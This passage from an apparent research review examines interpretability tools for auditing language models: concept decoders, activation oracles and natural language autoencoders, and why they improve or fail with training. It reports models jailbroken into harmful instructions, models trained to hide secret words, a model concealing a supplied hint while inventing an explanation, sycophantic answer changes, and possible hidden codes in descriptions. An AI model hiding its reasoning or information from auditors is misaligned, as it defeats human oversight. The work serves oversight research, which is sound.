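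Without a repair, many concepts died and coverage fell, even though the prediction loss kept improving. Concepts that were rarely or never active also tended to be hard to interpret. The repair looks for concepts that have not been active in the last million tokens. For each activation a, it takes the 500 of these that come closest to being active and adds

−(ε/500) Σ wᵢ · a

to the loss, where wᵢ is the encoder direction of concept i and ε is 0.0001. This pulls the dead concepts towards activations they nearly matched, and it kept most concepts in use. Two other remedies didn't work: scaling all concepts to the same length, and starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing the number.

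Huang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the same text to find out why both measures still began to level off past 100 million tokens. Below 36 million tokens, the new system's concepts were better than those of SAEs with 16 or 50 active entries. With more data, the concepts from the SAEs with 50 active entries became better than the new system's. Allowing the new system more active concepts didn't help in preliminary tests.

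The new system differs from an SAE in three ways. It has a trained decoder, it looks ahead to later tokens, and its loss depends on predicted text instead of reconstructed activations. The researchers therefore built two intermediate models. Both reconstruct activations like an SAE, but their loss is the KL divergence between Llama's predictions with the original activation and its predictions with the reconstructed one, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical. One model compared predictions at the same tokens, and the other compared them at later tokens.

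| Model | Trained decoder | Looks ahead | Loss based on | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 50 active entries | No | No | Activations | No |
| First intermediate model | No | No | Predictions | Yes |
| Second intermediate model | No | Yes | Predictions | Yes |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Yes | Yes | Predictions | Yes |

Both intermediate models levelled off, and their coverage fell as data increased. Neither has a trained decoder, and the first doesn't look ahead, so the most likely cause is the prediction-based loss. Huang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this loss may be too easy to optimise, which would make its training signal sparser than that of reconstruction. Another possibility is that much of the information in an activation has little effect on the next few tokens, so learning a concept for it would hardly lower the prediction loss, even if an auditor wanted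 that concept. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one language model and at most 144 million tokens.

The system still became more useful with training. The researchers taught the decoder to answer questions about 78 user attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. Its accuracy was generally higher when the system had first trained on more text. From 36 million tokens onward, it matched LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the activations directly.

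In a second test, the researchers used jailbreaks to make Llama explain how to do 50 harmful things, and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. The decoder's answers mentioned the harmful act more often after more training. For a jailbreak disguised as a dream, they mentioned it 50% of the time, compared with under 30% for every other method. For the most complicated jailbreak, they began to mention it only after about 72 million tokens of training. Bypassing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the success rate on that jailbreak, so the activations contained relevant information that the concepts left out.

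The third test gave Llama the answer to a difficult question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked directly, Llama usually made up a clever method instead of mentioning the hint. The decoder revealed the hint more often than Llama did, although with 16 concepts it rarely succeeded before 72 million tokens.

All these tests stopped at 72 million tokens, before the concepts had clearly levelled off, so they don't show whether the answers would have kept improving afterwards. Answers can also improve without a more readable dictionary. In a fourth test, the researchers added the direction for a known idea, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations. The decoder got better at naming the idea with more training, and it named the idea far more often than LatentQA did. But of the 16 dictionary entries closest to the added direction, more were about the right idea in the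 ordinary SAE than in the new system.

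## Why does more training not reliably improve models that answer questions about activations?

An activation oracle has no dictionary to inspect, so its value depends on whether skill at the training questions carries over to the auditor's questions. It often does, but in some cases extra training on the model under audit makes an oracle worse at finding what is hidden in that model.

### How an oracle learns to read activations

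Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and train a LoRA adapter on it. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one or more tokens. The oracle then gets a prompt with one placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, each recorded activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

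h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the existing one, so activations from different layers have a similar influence. Training then raises the probability of each token in the known answer. The full training set has a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the target's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
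| Yes-or-no questions from seven datasets | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before (or after) these? |

Predicting nearby text needs no human labels, because any document supplies both the activations and the right answer. The oracle never has to predict the tokens whose activations it receives, so it can't answer by simply decoding those tokens.

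### Adding new kinds of task

Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with oracles trained on the first task, the first two, and all three, across twelve combinations of model and evaluation. The oracles trained on all three tasks did best in ten combinations and were within error of the best in the other two.

The evaluations were quite unlike the training questions. In one, the researchers fine-tuned target models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave a target only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference to its accuracy.

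Each new task also added examples, so the researchers partly separated the effect of more tasks from the effect of more examples on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of the first two tasks and another on 400,000 examples, 60% of which were nearby-text prediction. The second oracle did better on most evaluations, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall.

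More varied training data also made the results depend less on the learning rate. When the task was to identify which gender a model attributed to its user, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best. Training on the full mixture gave fairly stable results at all but the highest learning rate.

Some oracles do badly for ordinary technical reasons, which can show up in the loss. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model in which only a quarter of the layers use standard attention. The existing code matched module names found only in those layers, so the adapter left out the other layers, and the training loss stayed too high. After the researchers extended the adapter to the other layers and corrected an error in how the code selected activations,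 the oracle reached a validation loss comparable to that of the Qwen3-8B oracle. The loss is much less informative when an oracle learns its training task well but that task poorly matches the auditor's questions.

### Reciting text instead of answering

Karvonen and colleagues trained on all three tasks together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tried text prediction as a separate first stage. They did this to provide a comparison for their oracles built from natural language autoencoders. They trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same questions about instructions.

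The resulting oracles were often as good as those built from natural language autoencoders, and took less compute to train. But on the CoT Hints evaluation, the copies trained on two and three million sequences responded with attempts to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the question training had not overridden the models' existing tendency to reproduce text.

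The image classifiers kept a shortcut because clean images never penalised it, but the oracles' second training stage did penalise reciting text, which would usually be a wrong answer to a training question. The oracles may have learned to answer familiar questions and fallen back on reciting when a question was unfamiliar. If so, they were undertrained on questions, and a longer or more varied second stage might fix the problem. The published comparison varies only the length of the first stage, so it can't establish whether this explanation is right.

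Rewording a question also changed scores on these evaluations by up to about 10% in either direction. Small differences between checkpoints are therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the recitation was clear from reading the answers.

Mixing tasks is one way to protect a skill during later training. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that an oracle trained on tasks one after another forgot those no longer in its training data. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. But mixing alone brought no meaningful gain when they trained an oracle on 90% text prediction and 10% conversational questions, then reversed the proportions for a second pass.

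### When the loss falls but the answers don't improve

Bauer and colleagues report that the loss on nearby-text prediction falls very regularly with more training. They warn that the oracle may only be fitting surface statistics of the text, which would not meaningfully improve its performance on evaluations.

Suppose a model has read a multiplication problem and worked out the answer, but has not yet written it. Its activations contain information about both the problem's wording and its answer. An oracle trained to predict the preceding words needs only the wording. Training it to predict the following words is not much better on ordinary web pages, because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, the earlier text is often enough to predict them. An oracle can therefore lower its loss for a long time by recovering text more exactly, without learning to report what the model has worked out.

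Text prediction is still a large part of training. It makes up 37.5% of the training data for the Qwen3.6-27B oracle used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). Another 37.5% is about the user, and the remaining 25% trains the oracle to predict the target's own responses or next reasoning step.

To find out what does help, Bauer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B oracles on 50 million tokens each, changing one part of the method at a time. They scored the oracles on a new benchmark of eleven tests, adjusted so that chance performance scores 0. The original method scored 0.244. Replacing the dataset of questions about instructions raised this to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change.

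They had suspected that the old dataset encouraged vague answers and guesses. It asks about details of a complicated prompt, but the activations supplied to the oracle often don't contain the answer, so the oracle can do no better than a plausible guess, and training rewards it for guessing well. For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations.

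Replacing web text with the target model's own writing in the prediction task raised the original score to 0.274. Supplying activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one also helped. All the changes together, including injecting the activations more strongly, raised the score to 0.435.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say the main benefit is an oracle that is easier to use. The oracle's score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They saw most of the improvement on evaluations within the first 10% of training, and they expect longer training to raise the scores somewhat without changing which method does best.

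Oracles trained on the exact task an auditor cares about also showed limited gains. They consistently matched linear probes on a set of difficult tasks about interpreting a model's reasoning, but never clearly beat them. The activations may hold little further information about those tasks, or the training may not have taught the oracles to extract it. Either way, an auditor with enough labels for such a task can get the same accuracy from a linear probe, which takes much less compute.

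Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle to prefer answers that a language model judge rated higher, but it often collapsed into giving very similar answers. Reinforcement learning with a detailed rubric improved results on some evaluations and worsened them on others. The main obstacle was that the judge's ratings didn't reliably separate good answers from bad ones, so optimising harder for them would not necessarily have produced a better oracle.

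### Answering from reconstructed text

An oracle that can recover nearby text can use it to answer questions. Suppose a passage mentions modular arithmetic and an auditor asks what the model is unsure about. The oracle might reconstruct the phrase and answer "modular arithmetic" without detecting any uncertainty. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer may be right, but an auditor with the transcript could have found it by reading.

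*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested how well text inversion works by using one model to rebuild the input text from the activations and a separate model to answer questions from that text alone. This did as well on half of the tasks as Patchscopes, an earlier method that has a language model describe activations without special training. The input text could partly explain performance on the other half.

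In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks chosen so that nearby text does not reveal the answer. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

In an arithmetic task, the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target had written any of it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another task, the target had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this reasoning from ordinary reasoning, though the way the researchers scored yes-or-no answers may explain part of this failure.

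The remaining task used puzzles that lacked a necessary fact. The researchers took short, neutral snippets that the target had written in identical words for both complete and incomplete puzzles, although it had different information in the two cases. The oracle gave the same verdict on 53 of 54 snippets.

The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course, so Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to see what the explanations depended on. In one example, the model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391 and then written "Wait". The researchers replaced the identity with a check of the last digit, but didn't change the tokens whose activations the oracle received. The oracle's explanation correctly switched to digits. But the words "units digit" now appeared just before those tokens, and the oracle's other correct answers also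 mostly repeated nearby keywords.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. This happened when Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, because the oracle had learned the same facts in its original training. They recommend repeating every evaluation without the activations to see how many of the answers the oracle could have given anyway.

These results don't mean text inversion explains everything such tools do. In the test with invented biographies, the input contained only a name, so the oracle could not have found the favourite food in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar evidence for a related tool. Three models, each trained to hint at a different secret word, processed the same text, and one verbalizer gave a different answer for each. If the verbalizer had only reconstructed the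 text, it would have given the same answer each time.

Better training can also make an oracle depend more on the activations. The benchmark by Bauer and colleagues includes a test that uses identical tokens from different contexts, and their changes considerably improved the score on it. This is weaker evidence than the secret-word result because an oracle could pass by reconstructing the earlier text that made the contexts different.

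*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the work between two models. The first rebuilds a text from an activation without seeing any question, and the second answers from that text alone. This may prevent one kind of confabulation, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a question gives an oracle something to build a false answer around. But the second model can't report anything the rebuilt text leaves out.

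### Blind spots inherited from the audited model

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an oracle trained on a suspect model's own activations did worse than a general one, although an auditor might expect the specialist to do better.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model knows a secret word but must never say it. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Some copies learned to give helpful hints, and others learned to refuse. The researchers trained one oracle on each copy's activations and one on the original Qwen3-8B's activations, using the same training questions for all of them. They asked each oracle for the secret word. The table gives the results for copies that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on the game.

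| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles found it harder to read the copies that refused, and the differences between oracles were smaller there.

The loss was mostly confined to the word that the model hid during the oracle's training. Bersia and Gaintseva trained another model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and recorded its activations while it gave hints. The original-model oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" only 0.011 but still gave "moon" 0.239. With the oracle trained on the "moon" model, "moon" fell to 0.143 and "leaf" rose slightly to 0.069. The effect was weaker for oracles trained on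 copies whose fine-tuning data was half ordinary conversation.

Information about the word still reached the oracle's activations. When the audited model gave hints, a linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations identified which of the five words that model was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The probe did about equally well on the original-model oracle. But its training and test examples came from the same ten audited models, so it may have learned to recognise each model by some other trace of its fine-tuning.

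Bersia and Gaintseva also changed the oracle directly by removing the adapter's updates from six of its 36 layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "wave", it rose from 0.126 to about 0.37. Removing them from the first six layers reduced the hidden word's probability almost to zero, so the oracle needs those updates to work at all. The middle-layer updates seem to cause part of the blind spot. But the researchers tested this only on each oracle's own word, with 20 hints per word, so the removal might also have helped the oracles read other words.

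An oracle with a blind spot may still be confident. On hints about "leaf", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave its top guess an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the original-model oracle did, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. Checking whether repeated answers agree might not catch such errors, because the oracle could repeat the same wrong word. This check helped in a similar secret-word task, where Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, although only 19.4% of the questions passed the filter.

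Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot for behaviour that is not a secret. They used versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that preferred Italian food or fixated on military submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model was poor at detecting that preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle built on a neutral model did. The oracle built on a submarine model showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers repeated the secret-word experiment with Gemma-2-9B, oracles again did worst on the model they were built from.

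They offer a tentative explanation. For a prompt x, the activation is roughly

a(x) = μ + t(x) + q(x)

where μ is the model's average activation, t(x) reflects the topic of the prompt, and q(x) is the trace of the unwanted behaviour. The training questions are all about the topic. The oracle therefore learns to ignore μ, which is always there and never helps with an answer. If the model behind the training activations has the unwanted behaviour, q(x) is also present throughout training and also never helps, so the oracle learns to ignore it too. An oracle trained on a neutral model has had no reason to ignore q(x), and can still describe it when it appears.

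If this explanation is right, more activations from the same model would not help, because mentioning Italian food would be as wrong an answer to the new training questions as to the old ones. Another possible explanation is that an oracle built from a secretive model inherits its tendency to withhold information. This can't be the full explanation, because Bersia and Gaintseva built all their oracles on the original Qwen3-8B and used the secretive copies only as a source of training activations.

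If the explanation is right, the training data should include activations from many models with different behaviours, along with questions about those behaviours, so that the trace varies between examples and helps predict the answer. Bauer and colleagues suggest training on activations from fine-tuned models for a different reason, to make oracles better at comparing models. The blind spots are a reason to use more than one fine-tuned model.

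It is unclear how much this matters for real audits. The affected oracles were for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and researchers had deliberately given each audited model a narrow behaviour that left a trace in much of what it did. A backdoor that only a rare phrase activates might leave no trace in most of the training activations, so the oracle would have less opportunity to learn to ignore it. Fornasiere and colleagues also note that they studied a worst case, in which the model fully expresses the behaviour before oracle training begins. Real behaviours may emerge gradually during pretraining, which may leave no clean earlier version to train an oracle on. An oracle trained on an early checkpoint might still work on later ones, but this needs testing.

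Both studies compare finished oracles, so they don't show when the blind spot develops. Bersia and Gaintseva saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, and asking each one for the secret word would help show when. If recovery rose and then fell, the oracle would have learned to read the word before it learned to leave it out, and stopping training earlier might avoid much of the damage.

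## Why can descriptions of activations become less true as reconstruction improves?

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without known answers. Its score depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the verbalizer's description. False descriptions can score well too, as true ones can, if they help the reconstructor tell activations apart.

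### How NLA training works

An untrained language model given an activation as input produces nonsense, so NLA training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They gave the same texts to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to list four or five features a language model would rely on to predict the next words, with the last feature describing the very end of the text. Claude never received the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what they contain. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

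The two models then train together without summaries. The verbalizer's reward for a text z is higher the closer the rebuilt activation AR(z) is to the original h:

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that earn higher rewards. The reconstructor trains on the same texts by ordinary regression, which moves AR(z) closer to h. A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from how it wrote after the warm start.

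The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations are at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs for Claude models ended between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same amount.

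This loss does not reward truth. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the names "Alice" and "Sarah" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction loss would be unchanged, even though every true statement about who was in the text would become false. Training does favour the ordinary meanings of words, because the warm start and the KL penalty keep the verbalizer close to Claude's style of summary, and the reconstructor begins as part of a language model that already uses words normally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

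### How a false detail can lower the loss

Reconstruction can also improve while descriptions become less true. For example, a set of texts might be about four women, Alice, Anna, Beth and Bella, who appear equally often. From an activation, the verbalizer can identify only whether the name starts with A or B. If it always writes "a woman", the description is true, but the reconstructor can only return the average of all four activations. If it writes "Alice" for both A names and "Beth" for both B names, the reconstructor can return the average of the right pair, which lowers the loss even though half of the names are now wrong.

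"Alice or Anna" would be true and allow equally good reconstruction. But it uses more of the text's limited length, and training doesn't penalize a wrong guess.

Lek and colleagues give an example that fits this account. The source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description was correct that the text referred to a real name, but the names it included were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, though the last two resemble "Grizzell".

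Chalnev independently developed a method similar to Anthropic's and found the same kind of substitution in the open model Qwen3-8B. The warm start used question answering and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of Claude's summaries. One description of a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev converted descriptions back into activations, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the correct one 95.7% of the time.

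Some of the errors occur even when the activations contain the correct information. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, Chalnev's verbalizer never gave the exact answer and included its first digit in the description about half the time. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time.

### What changed while Anthropic's NLAs trained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores rose with training on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. They also built an NLA for the test model that exploits invented biases of reward models. The NLA's descriptions generally mentioned this behaviour more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike about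 halfway through.

Writing quality fell steadily over the same period, while the rate of false claims about the input text was substantial but roughly flat. The team considers this flat rate evidence that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation. The fall in writing quality may be partly avoidable. The team had applied a logarithm to the reward, and in informal experiments without it, training was slower but the writing was considerably better at the same FVE.

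The runs that turned into garbled text without a warm start raised the possibility of a hidden code, in which the words carry information that a human reader can't see. To look for one, the researchers altered finished descriptions and measured how much the FVE dropped. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French all caused small drops that did not grow with training. If the descriptions had used a code that depended on exact wording or order, the FVE should have dropped much more.

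Shortening the text to two or three sentences also caused a large drop in reconstruction quality, as did rewriting it to be coherent. The researchers expected this because both changes remove information, and the second removes contradictory claims. At least one of any two contradictory claims is false, so the drop after the coherence rewrite suggests that some false claims were helping the reconstructor, unless the rewrite also removed useful true ones.

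Paraphrase and translation can't detect a code that uses false content, because they preserve that content. If "a red mirror" stands for something unrelated to mirrors, the French version still mentions a red mirror. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on stories and market scenes built from templates, where the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false words. A second reconstructor, trained without the original NLA's descriptions, relied on those words far less but still used true claims. These results from toy systems show that such codes can form, but not that they are common in NLAs for large models.

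### Which claims the reconstructor uses

If reconstruction depended mainly on true claims, more training might make descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this premise. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. But both patterns were noisy, so an auditor can't use the reconstructor to check individual claims.

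Later tests suggest that most individual details matter little to reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from Anthropic's public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a public NLA's reconstructor to choose between competing descriptions. The reconstructor selected the NLA's description of the right activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The paper treated the original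 descriptions as true, although they probably contained false claims too. The test is therefore better evidence that one more false claim has little effect on reconstruction than that the reconstructor can't identify a fully true description.

In a July 2026 post, a researcher reported a different result after replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once. In an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, this lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topic and style but keeping the details lowered it by 0.072. About 90% of the original details were already false. Details may therefore affect reconstruction as a group even if changing one has little effect. But some replacements also changed the subject, such as "Stripe Payment" for "Bing Maps", so a misleading theme may have caused part of the drop.

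Anthropic's editing experiment provides evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meanings of words. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the NLA's description to mention a mouse instead. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld argue of a similar experiment that the added vector carries the content of the edit. The model may react to it as it would to a new instruction, even if the original description was wrong about what the model represented.

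### Starting from false descriptions

If the loss barely differs between true and false descriptions, the warm start could determine which kind an NLA produces. A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested this in summer 2026. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration, and varied only the summaries used for the warm start.

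In the first experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used part of the 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor.

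The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, only 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

In the main experiment, Claude had to write summaries in which every statement was false, but it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. With these summaries, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 during the warm start, compared with 0.61 for normal summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two NLAs had nearly the same FVE.

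To measure truth, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 split descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with partial credit. The scores measure agreement with the text because nobody knows exactly what the model was computing.

| Warm start | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
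| Deliberately false summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Two further runs ended at almost the same FVE with quite different texts. One used only each summary's paragraph about the last token, and reached 0.67 after 540 steps instead of 780. The other, a quick follow-up, first trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens. The verbalizer quoted them poorly after the warm start, but the run also reached 0.67, with descriptions that resembled loose imitations of the source.

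The false start and the normal start reached nearly the same reconstruction loss, leaving 32% and 30% of the variance unexplained. The difference is small enough that another random seed might reverse it. The losses are probably so close because much of the FVE comes from the end of the text. Earlier work had found that removing the paragraph about the last token made reconstruction much worse, while removing the other two paragraphs had little effect. All these NLAs had learned to convey the last token, so the rest of their descriptions could differ greatly without much effect on reconstruction.

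The warm start had a lasting effect on how true the descriptions were, but this doesn't prove that the NLAs were stuck in separate basins. The KL penalty in Anthropic's recipe pulls each verbalizer towards its own warm start, so the two runs had slightly different objectives, and the second was penalized for moving away from false summaries. The penalty was too weak to preserve the remarks about Carthage, but it could still matter where different summaries give nearly the same reconstruction loss. Continuing both runs with the same penalty, or with none, would help show whether the starting weights alone keep the runs different.

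The fall in accuracy from 21% to 7.6% is evidence of pressure away from truth, because a tie alone would not explain a drop of nearly two thirds. The guessing in the Alice and Anna example could produce such pressure. The rise from 0.08% to 0.7% suggests weak pressure toward truth when almost all the descriptions are false. Both runs may have been approaching the same low accuracy, but longer training would be needed to find out. The team tested only one small model, with one run from each start, and neither run shows how well mostly true descriptions could reconstruct the activations.

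### Why the studies disagree about false claims

Anthropic found a level rate of false claims, while two later groups found that accuracy fell. The studies differed in several ways.

| Study | Models | Judge and measure | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Language model judge; false claims about the input text | Roughly flat |
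| MATS experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8; average truth score per claim | True claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Unsupported content rose by up to 11 percentage points |

Model size may be part of the explanation. Lek and colleagues graded four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and the share of contradicted or unsupported claims was 92.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 83.1% for the 12-billion one, and about 76% for those with 27 and 70 billion. A larger verbalizer may recover details more accurately and so guess less often. But the four models come from different families, and nobody has published how this share changes during training for the larger ones, using the same judge.

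Training details also matter. Lek and colleagues' own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 83.7%, nine points below that of Anthropic's released NLA for the same model. Their warm start used summaries written by another Qwen model instead of by Claude. The MATS figure for true claims can't be compared directly with either rate, because its judge gave partial credit and skipped claims it couldn't assess.

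Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of claims an NLA makes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for finer details. If an NLA with these rates made equal numbers of claims about themes and finer details, its overall accuracy would be 44%. If training shifted the mix to one claim about a theme for every four about finer details, accuracy would fall to 32%, although neither kind of claim had become less reliable. Grading the two kinds separately at each checkpoint would show how much of the decline comes from such a shift.

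A more specific description can be more useful even if more of it is false. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge a question that had opposite answers for the two texts. The judge saw only an NLA's description, and it relied more on information specific to the correct text as training progressed. In all three models, most of this gain came within the first few hundred updates, so an auditor might be able to stop training early and keep much of the benefit.

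Anthropic advises auditors to look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more often true. This may filter out many false details, but it would not catch an error that the NLA makes consistently.

### Rewarding something other than reconstruction

The July 2026 post describes an attempt to reward truth directly, starting from an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B whose FVE had risen from 0.185 to 0.413 during ordinary training. A panel of ten language model judges preferred this NLA's descriptions to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

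The author then added a fact-checking term to the reward, equal to the share of names, numbers and similar details in the description that also appear in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and 17, and the text contains only Jake, the term is 0.5.

| Further training steps | Details found in the text | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.413 |
| 400 | 26.8% | 0.417 |
| 800 | 41.7% | 0.419 |

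The judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time. The share of details found in the text more than tripled without lowering FVE, which supports the idea of a near-tie. But FVE might have risen further if the same 800 steps had used the old reward, and the post doesn't report that comparison. This is also one author's work on one model. The term checks only for matching strings, and a verbalizer could raise its score by mentioning fewer details or by attaching a correct name to a false statement.

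A fact-checking reward also needs a source to check descriptions against. Checking the source text can show whether it mentions Jake, but not whether the model suspects it is being tested. Lek and colleagues warn that training against the source text could make descriptions less likely to include information found only in the activations.

Their own method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction task instead. An ordinary reconstructor minimizes its loss by returning the average of all activations that fit a description, up to scaling, so it gains nothing from information that leaves this average unchanged. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best possible loss stays the same.

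In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps. The verbalizer's reward combines results across many noise levels.

Fewer claims were contradicted or unsupported with this reward than with ordinary reconstruction: 71.9% instead of 83.7% for Qwen, 60.8% instead of 77.8% for Gemma, and 72.8% instead of 81.3% for Apertus. The descriptions were about as useful on average, and their writing deteriorated less. However, most claims were still contradicted or unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require descriptions to be true either.

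Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor depended on. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences in ways that increased it, but a separate check showed no improvement. Dingeto then trained the audited model itself to keep chosen facts easy for a linear probe to read. In the toy systems, new NLAs stated those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they did so about 45% of the time, compared with almost never without the change. This method requires retraining the audited model and deciding in advance which facts to preserve.

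## Why do reward models stay wrong as preference data grows?

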